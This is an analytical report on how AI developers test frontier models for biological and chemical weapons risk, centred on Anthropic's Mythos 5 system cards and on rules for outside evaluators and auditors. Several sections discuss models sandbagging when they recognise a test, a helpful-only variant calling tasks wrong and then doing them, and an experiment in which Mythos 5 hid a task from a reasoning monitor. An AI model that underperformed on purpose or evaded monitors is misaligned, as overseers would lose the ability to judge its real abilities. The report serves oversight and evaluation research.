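Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, provided the two automated tests for CB-2. In one, the model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the values for others and designs new sequences with high values. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5 scored above the 75th percentile of this group on design and above the 90th on prediction. In the other test, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will form a working outer shell. Mythos 5 did best of the Claude models tested, and it kept its performance when given misleading training data that made the others worse.

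None of these scores could have settled the verdict. Anthropic calls success on the Dyno tests an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability, so a success leaves the verdict open, although a failure could have supported "not crossed". Every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards has also passed the benchmark for the virus test, so it no longer distinguishes between recent models.

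Anthropic instead gives two weaknesses as the main reasons for its verdict, both drawn from human testing. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carrying it out even after noticing a flaw, and it missed how small errors add up over a long project. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

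Anthropic also discounted the impressive results for two general reasons: AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and language models. The second reason is weak for this threshold because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which could hire people who know how to use a model, as Anthropic did for its exercises. Anthropic itself expects that better prompting and harnesses could largely fix two of the faults the testers found, inventing citations and forgetting constraints during long sessions.

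How much the experts' report should change a reader's estimate depends on how often they would find serious weaknesses in models above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader takes "near the border" to mean a 40% chance that Mythos 5 is above the threshold, and that expert testers would report serious weaknesses in 90% of models below it. If they would report them in only 10% of models above it, their report lowers the reader's estimate to 7%. But experts who spend days looking for faults usually find some. If they would report serious weaknesses in half of the models above the threshold, the estimate falls only to 27%. The card gives readers little basis for choosing between the 10% and 50% rates.

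Readers can tell that the verdict on Mythos 5 is uncertain mostly because Anthropic says so. If Anthropic had published the same evidence with a confident verdict, it would have been hard to show that the confidence was misplaced. Anthropic states benchmarks for the automated tests before the results, but it doesn't say what result in the human exercises, such as an expert rating or a number of successful plans, would have meant that the threshold was crossed.

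*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had already found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, and that readers had too little information about the other tests to interpret the results. As models pass the benchmarks, more of the verdict depends on those other tests.

### The generalists who beat the specialists

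Anthropic describes the crop disease exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

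That is plausible, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places. If each specialist team had been three times as likely as each generalist team to win whichever place was being decided, that chance would have been about one in 22. The result is therefore about four times as likely if the teams were equal as if specialists had that advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. Expert knowledge may have mattered less on this task than Anthropic expected.

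The graders also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. The teams took two days, which implies a speed-up of 20 to 48 times. If the estimate refers to one person's working days, the gain per person is half as large, because each team had two members. The graders also did not do the work themselves, so their estimate cannot replace a control group.

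### Testing of the later models

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, examines the next card, from September 2026. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but object that the verdict depends too much on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some evaluations, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

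The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation on Dyno's RNA task. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers say a suitable scientist is paid $150 to $250 an hour, so the human effort would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, though they put the ratio at 2 to 10. The June card offers some support for their suspicion. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 graded reports of earlier attempts, 24 hours of tool use and twice as many tokens, it improved on every measure except prediction over the whole set of sequences. Some of that gain came from the reports, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget.

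The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a similar checkpoint to examine for other risks. In the biological testing of Mythos 5, Deloitte supplied red-teamers, Frontier Design ran the crop exercise, and SecureBio and others helped to build tests. But the card includes no independent opinion from any of them on whether the model crossed CB-2. Writing or grading one test doesn't amount to endorsing the overall conclusion, because the organisation may not have seen the rest of the evidence. The reviewers suggest that an outside assessor should see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

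The Next Web makes a similar point about the August risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of such reports but has not done so. Anthropic also redacted an incident from the report. Claude had read the passage, judged it important and said Anthropic could publish it in some form.

The newest card covers Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes its account of two further 16-hour exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that the bacteriophage reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team with bacteriophage experts wrote the best one. The 72.5 days for Mythos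 5 came from a different task, so the lower figures do not mean that the later models were weaker.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic acknowledges was not necessarily due to the model's ability. Low feasibility scores may therefore partly reflect clumsy software, which a determined team could replace.

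thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but calls such decisions "a function of vibes", and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He is not convinced that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That criticism applies equally to the earlier cards. A rise from 8.4 days to 15 is evidence of progress, but without a stated limit it can't show how close the model has come to CB-2.

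| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Serious help to people with basic training not ruled out | CB-2 not crossed, but "much less clear" than before | CB-2 not crossed |
| Participants | Groups of 8 to 10 | Five teams of three, ten chemists, six teams of two, and red-teaming panels | 16 people in each of two exercises |
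| Time | Up to two days | 16 hours for the crop exercise, otherwise not stated | 16 hours |
| Comparison without the model | Internet-only group | Three internet-only chemists; graders' estimate for the crop exercise | Graders' estimate, and participants' own opinions |
| Main result | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures with the model | Generalists beat specialists, but every catastrophic plan had critical gaps | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
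| Outside organisations | SepalAI and Mercor recruited; Deloitte graded | Deloitte, Frontier Design, Dyno and SecureBio, among others | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model |

The last entry for Mythos 5.2 comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which does not specify which of the three organisations tested biology. The comparison row shows that testing has become less rigorous since 2025. For Opus 4, Anthropic measured what people did without the model, but in the later exercises it mostly asked participants to imagine how they would have done without it. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but people often misjudge what they would have managed otherwise.

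### Why more effort cannot fix a model that holds back

Longer hours and better experts raise sensitivity only if the model shows its ability when the testers find the right approach. A model that recognises a test might sandbag, perhaps to avoid the stricter safeguards that a strong result would bring. Let s₀ be the sensitivity of a test on a model that always tries its best, and let d be the probability that a model with the dangerous ability successfully hides it throughout the testing. The sensitivity is then:

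s = s₀(1 − d)

A test that always detects the danger in a willing model (s₀ = 1) still has a sensitivity of only 1 − d. If d is 0.2, more testing of the same kind cannot raise the sensitivity above 80%. A reader who was 20% sure that the model was dangerous would still be 4.8% sure after a null result from unlimited testing. If d were zero, the same result would lower the estimate to zero. Testers have to reduce d, for example by training the model to perform or by finding signs in its reasoning that it is holding back.

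A model that recognises a test may still answer as well as it can. In one transcript that Anthropic published, the helpful-only Mythos 5 recognised the DNA screening task as an evaluation and used this as part of its reason for helping. Recognition probably raised the score there, because the model might have been more reluctant if it had thought the request was real. The worry with a null result is instead that the model recognised the test and did less than it could.

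### What Anthropic checked

For Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, of which 1,700 came from automated CB-1 tests of the helpful-only variant. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and other suspicious signs. A researcher then read the nine it flagged. In six, the tested model considered refusing but decided to make a real effort. In two, it intended not to try too hard at evading DNA screening. In the ninth, it declined to use an unfair trick to improve its score.

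The eight transcripts about harmful or dual-use tasks make up about one in 200 of the biological transcripts. Anthropic found no concerning case in the final model and thought the variant's hesitation probably had no significant effect. The outputs did not seem materially worse, and the variant usually pointed out the limitations of its work, so experts talking with it would have noticed and pushed further. The most important evidence also came from harmless tasks such as the crop exercise, where the model had no moral reason to hold back.

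The last argument is the strongest, but it addresses only reluctance to do harm. A model that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards would also have a motive to do badly on a harmless test if it understood the test's purpose. Anthropic also notes that none of the tests in the transcript check was critical to its verdicts. So the check was best at finding problems in the evidence that mattered least for CB-2.

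It also relied on one Claude model to spot signs of underperformance in another, and Anthropic does not report what share of known cases the grader catches. If it catches half, nine flagged transcripts suggest about nine more that nobody read. A larger problem is that a model may hold back without mentioning it in its reasoning. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told Mythos 5 to carry out a hidden task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. The model almost never succeeded with ordinary instructions, but an automated search found instructions that raised its success rate to 9.2%. Because the model was told to do this, the result is not evidence that it hides its intentions unprompted, but it does mean that reasoning with no signs of underperformance is weaker evidence of honest effort than it appears.

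Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only variant's behaviour. It found few differences from the normal model, except that the variant tended to say a harmful task was wrong and then do it anyway.

To measure whether Mythos 5 recognized tests, Anthropic recorded how often it mentioned being tested, asked it afterwards how likely it thought this was, and looked for signs of recognition in its internal activity. Recognition was generally high, though the model did not always put it into words. The measures agreed only weakly, so they may capture different things or may be unreliable. Researchers then suppressed internal signals linked to recognition in 200 test scenarios. Suppressing one of these signals led the model to mention being tested less often and misbehave more, for example by accepting permission it could not verify.

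These scenarios tested whether the model behaves well, and its willingness to help with weapons stayed close to zero throughout. They don't show whether recognizing a test changes how well it does biology. By November that question was more pressing, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic concedes that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic could check for an effect on biology performance directly by repeating the Dyno tests with the same internal signals suppressed. If the scores rose, the original results had understated the model's ability, and Anthropic could publish the size of the change without revealing any sequences.

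## Rules on evaluators' access and what they must disclose

Several outside organisations helped Anthropic test Mythos 5, but the system card contains no opinion from any of them on the overall verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant outsiders access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Since 2025, regulators, evaluators and government institutes have written rules and guidance on what outsiders should receive and what they should report. Much of it is voluntary, and under the most demanding rules, the details go to a regulator rather than the public.

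### What the EU's regulator receives and what the public sees

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four named risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

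Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what a realistic attacker could manage, and leave a safety margin in case their elicitation was weak. For example, if a model scores 45% on a test where 50% would be unacceptable, and better harnesses have typically added ten points, the developer should not treat 45% as safe. The testing team must have expertise in both AI and the danger being tested, which is the reason OpenAI gave for pairing biologists with red-teamers. The team should have at least 20 business days for most tests.

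Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless its safety is similar to that of a model that has already been through the process or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to any reasoning the model writes out before answering, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

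Developers report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They owe the public much less:

| Detail | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All results relevant to the risk, with scoring and human comparisons | A high-level description |
| Elicitation | How the developer elicited the model | Nothing specific |
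| Sample answers | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Nothing |
| Access and resources | What internal and outside testers had | Nothing specific |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and why the developer chose them or had none | Nothing specific |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Those that protect safeguards, security or commercial secrets |

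The Code requires the public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing how long its testers worked, their qualifications or which version of the model they tested. It would still have to tell the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. Anthropic did not publish such conditions for its CB-2 verdicts.

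The random samples are a useful check because the developer cannot choose the most flattering answers. If a model refused 30% of the questions in a test, five samples would include at least one refusal 83% of the time. If it refused 5%, they would include one only 23% of the time. Five samples can expose a test ruined by refusals, but they will usually miss a model's occasional attempts to hold back. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

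The office also needs staff with the time and expertise to interpret and question the unredacted reports it receives, because otherwise the reports do little to protect the public. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They worried that employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments in frontier AI.

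### Three levels of access

Under the Code, evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which leaves much room for argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the word more precise. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels:

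| Level | Access to the model | Information, in addition to the level above | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read answers and written reasoning; use helpful-only variants and checkpoints; turn filters off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model, change how it selects words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Detailed methods of internal tests, tool configurations and settings | At least 20 business days |
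| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and design custom training objectives | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods that go beyond the state of the art. This is their interpretation, and the AI Office may disagree.

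Evaluators who can see a model's probabilities are more likely to catch rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 200 attempts, they can find that 0.5% directly, whereas Gryphon's ten repeats in 2023 would usually have missed it. Probabilities help less with a long laboratory plan, which the model could word in many ways.

Actual access has often fallen below even AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays in April 2026, and the checkpoints it received still refused requests. Calling AL1 "best practice" is therefore misleading if readers take the phrase to mean what evaluators usually get. The paper also describes AL1 inconsistently. It says that evaluators at this level lack time to design their own tests, but elsewhere it considers AL1's 20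 business days long enough to do so.

### The same evaluation at each level

Suppose a biosecurity firm tests whether a new model can troubleshoot failed virology experiments as well as a specialist can, and the model has this ability but may not readily show it. The table gives invented probabilities that the firm would find the ability. It also shows how, by Bayes' theorem, a reader who was 20% sure the model had the ability should update after hearing that the firm found nothing.

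| Access | What the firm can add | Sensitivity | Reader's estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version only | Ordinary questions, many of them refused | 10% | 18.4% |
| AL1 | Questions to a helpful-only variant | 50% | 11.1% |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on harmless laboratory problems | 75% | 5.9% |
| AL3 | A search of internal activity for signs that the model is holding back | 90% | 2.4% |

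In this example, the largest gain comes from the helpful-only variant, which seems realistic for a model that refuses often. Fine-tuning or better tools might matter more for a model that rarely refuses. The AL3 figure is the most speculative, because Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tested a closed model with white-box access. The evidence for that figure comes from models whose weights are public.

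Suppose the firm has AL2 access for only five business days but needs eight to prepare its training data. It cannot fine-tune the model, so its sensitivity is no better than the 50% at AL1. A truthful statement that "the evaluators had fine-tuning access" would lead readers to underestimate the danger. A process disclosure should therefore report what evaluators did with their access as well as what the developer offered.

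If the developer explains which tests it has already run and which tools worked, the evaluator can make up for some lost time by not repeating those experiments. But the evaluator also becomes more likely to repeat the developer's mistakes, so it should still try some methods of its own.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside testing. Evaluators need enough technical access for the particular abilities they are testing. Charnock and colleagues report that the standard recommends giving evaluators relevant information on training, system prompts, earlier test results and known weaknesses. The forum also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users will be able to, which would apply to any open-weight model.

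SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard:

- **Access:** It asks for a version close to the released product and another without filters or safety training. It names the configurations it had for each test, and states in its public report if it considers its access insufficient.
- **Independence:** It may accept money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses its funding, or the lack of it, and other possible conflicts of interest.
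- **Control:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- **Methods:** It reports the tests, harnesses, tools, settings and dates of access, and explains how any shortage of access probably affected its judgement of the risk.
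- **Redactions:** It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The last commitment is especially useful to a reader of a null result. If a report withholds one of five tests and SecureBio states that this does not affect its conclusions, readers know that SecureBio does not consider the missing test a reason to reject the verdict. They still have to trust SecureBio, but they no longer have to guess whether the missing test produced the most alarming result. Anthropic made no such statement in its card for Mythos 5 about what it left out of its catastrophic scenario trial.

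Under SecureBio's rules on control, OpenAI could have asked METR to cut a reference from its review of gpt-oss only on the grounds that the reference was confidential business information.

SecureBio also has its own practices to guard against developers training their models on the test. It keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot identify individual questions and train for them. These measures mainly prevent inflated scores and do less to prevent a false null result, because practising the questions is unlikely to lower a model's score.

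The arrangement's main weakness is that evaluators judge their own compliance. SecureBio co-wrote the standard, decides whether its own access was sufficient, and may want to work with the same developer again. Publishing full reports lets readers check some of this, as they could when OpenAI misdescribed the safeguards of GPT-5.5. But if a developer refused access altogether, the evaluator might have no report in which to disclose the refusal.

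### Guidance from governments and OpenAI

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is broader and less specific than AEF-1. The ministry asks every evaluator to publish a test's purpose and methods, the model version and settings, the uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends transparency by default, with different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, except that a developer may need to know exactly how an evaluator defeated its safeguards to repair them.

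ISED also suggests that evaluators who withhold a hazardous question set explain how they created and validated the questions, describe the questions' general characteristics and perhaps add harmless invented examples. This information would have helped readers interpret the 33 private questions in the Claude Opus 4 card.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, the EU, Britain and the United States, gives more technical guidance. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026, it tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why they chose that setting and, if they tried to get around the safeguards, what happened. They should also record every change to their prompts and settings, including changes they abandoned. If a model mentions that it is being tested, they should report this with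 the results.

It also advises evaluators to develop their prompts on one part of a question set and report the score on another. Otherwise they may choose prompts that happen to suit those questions and overestimate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, 20% to 30% of the questions should be kept for the final score. On a test as small as OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 protocols, that would leave 10 to 16. With 13 questions and a score of 36%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 26 points, which is too wide to compare a model with experts.

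For a null result, however, overestimating the model is the safer mistake. If evaluators tune their prompts on the whole set and the model still scores far below the threshold, that is more convincing than a low score from a single untested prompt. The record of abandoned settings matters more here, because it shows how many ways the evaluators tried to raise the score.

The network's guidance does not cover red-teaming, expert assessment, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, the kinds of evidence on which Anthropic's recent verdicts mostly depend. In May 2026, OpenAI published its own guidance for third-party evaluators, meant to suit many kinds of test. It covers how evaluators can show that their findings are reproducible and what documentation should accompany them.

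The four sources of guidance are written for different readers. AEF-1 protects an evaluator's relationship with a developer, the Canadian post is mostly about communicating results, and the international document is a manual for running automated tests. An evaluator could follow the manual perfectly while under a contract that lets the developer suppress the findings.

### What California requires developers to publish

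California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They must also publish a general framework explaining how they use third parties to assess these risks. Developers may redact information for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

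The developer does not have to report how long the evaluators worked, what qualifications they had or which version of the model they tested. A sentence stating that two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks might be enough to comply, but it could describe very different roles. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers use outside assessments to confirm their claims, to add independent methods or to supplement their own expertise. A firm that supplies virologists for one exercise supplements the developer's expertise but does not confirm its claims.

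SB 53 and the Code overlap enough for a developer to prepare for both at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53. The AI Office receives far more detail under the Code than California's public does under SB 53, but SB 53 gives Californians a firmer right to a short published account.

### False and selective disclosures

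Under any of these rules, a developer can still lie about its testing process or disclose only the parts that make it look good. This is a serious objection because readers who cannot see the findings usually cannot see the testing either.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is small for a company with billions in revenue, but being caught would also damage its reputation. Detecting violations is a bigger problem than the size of the fine, because an official needs some reason to suspect a statement is false before investigating it.

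Selective disclosure is harder to punish because every published sentence may be true. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each with a 50% chance of finding a dangerous ability if the model has it, and publishes only a report that found nothing. If their chances are independent, at least one of the three will miss the ability 87.5% of the time. The published test appears to have a 50% chance of detecting the ability, but the developer's choice of which result to publish reduces that chance to 12.5%. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the model had the ability would lower that estimate to 11.1% if they took the report at face value, but should lower it only to 17.9%.

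Readers need to know how many evaluators the developer hired and whether each was free to publish, because a developer could otherwise release only the most reassuring results. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where it considers disclosure appropriate, which makes it harder for a developer to hide an alarming result. A company can also select among its own results by trying several harnesses and publishing only the lowest score, and readers cannot learn this from an outside evaluator's report.

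False claims also matter more if developers are more likely to make them about dangerous models. Suppose a reader expects a truthful test to have a sensitivity of 75%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer invented its account and did no useful testing. The sensitivity is then 60%, and a null result lowers the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 9.1% instead of 5.9%. If the developer would invent the account 40% of the time when its model is dangerous, the estimate falls only to 12.1%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a process disclosure is more useful when somebody has checked it.

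### How auditors would check the claims

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' claims and assess their practices against the developers' own policies, the law and industry standards. The auditors would examine confidential records and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do for companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information is not enough on its own, since much of it is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

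The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit provides:

| Level | What auditors can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with considerable reliance on what the company tells them | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
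| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe how deeply an evaluator can test a model, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how far an auditor has verified the company's account. An evaluator with AL2 access might fine-tune a model and still have to take the company's word that it is the version the public will use. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was useful, but an auditor working at a higher assurance level would want to see the internal results.

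Consider a developer that claims six experts spent 200 hours testing a helpful-only variant, that it also fine-tuned the model, and that it commissioned no other biological tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to evidence such as governance records, information on training and the use of computing, and interviews with staff. Applied to this invented claim, an audit might work as follows:

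| Claim | Evidence an auditor could examine | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Six experts spent 200 hours | Contracts, session records and interviews with the experts | Whether they spent the time well |
| They used a helpful-only variant | The version recorded in the test logs, and its refusal rate | Whether removing refusals had weakened it |
| The developer fine-tuned the model | Training records and the computing time used | Whether the training data were good enough |
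| There were no other tests | Payments and contracts with all evaluators, and internal decision records | Whether staff ran informal tests without recording them |

Most of this evidence contains no hazardous biological information. An auditor can confirm that a long training run took place by checking computing records, without reading any laboratory protocols. Judging how good the training was is harder, because someone with biological expertise has to examine the data. Readers need to know which of these checks the auditor did, as they do with the attestations that STREAM recommends.

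Even a perfect audit at AAL-4 would not make a weak test strong. If the testers had no helpful-only variant and the model refused throughout, the evaluation would be worthless, yet the auditor could accurately confirm every detail of it. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by having auditors choose their own criteria and methods, rather than only confirm that a company followed its plan. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model.

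### Costs and security risks

Deeper access carries risks besides misuse of helpful-only variants and leaks of elicitation techniques. Charnock and colleagues warn that the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's design, and that white-box access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several developers might accidentally pass commercial secrets between them.

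Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved operations remotely. A few people could examine the most sensitive material in a room on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Temporary accounts and records of every action would make misuse easier to detect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, but an auditor would then have to decide whether to trust the summary, which would be especially difficult if the system came from the company under audit.

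These precautions take staff time, and 20 business days of testing can delay a release. The developer may also change the model during that period, so that the evaluators' report covers a different version from the one released. A shorter round of testing on the final version would be a reasonable addition, since repeating a few tests could show whether the model's abilities had changed much.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already undertake outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for AL3, because companies that value the limited access they choose to give might judge deeper access very differently. The case for AL2 is better, since developers have already let outsiders fine-tune some models and see word probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable today.

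An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it, because it may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. Its staff would need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code have warned that it is hard for governments to hire such people.
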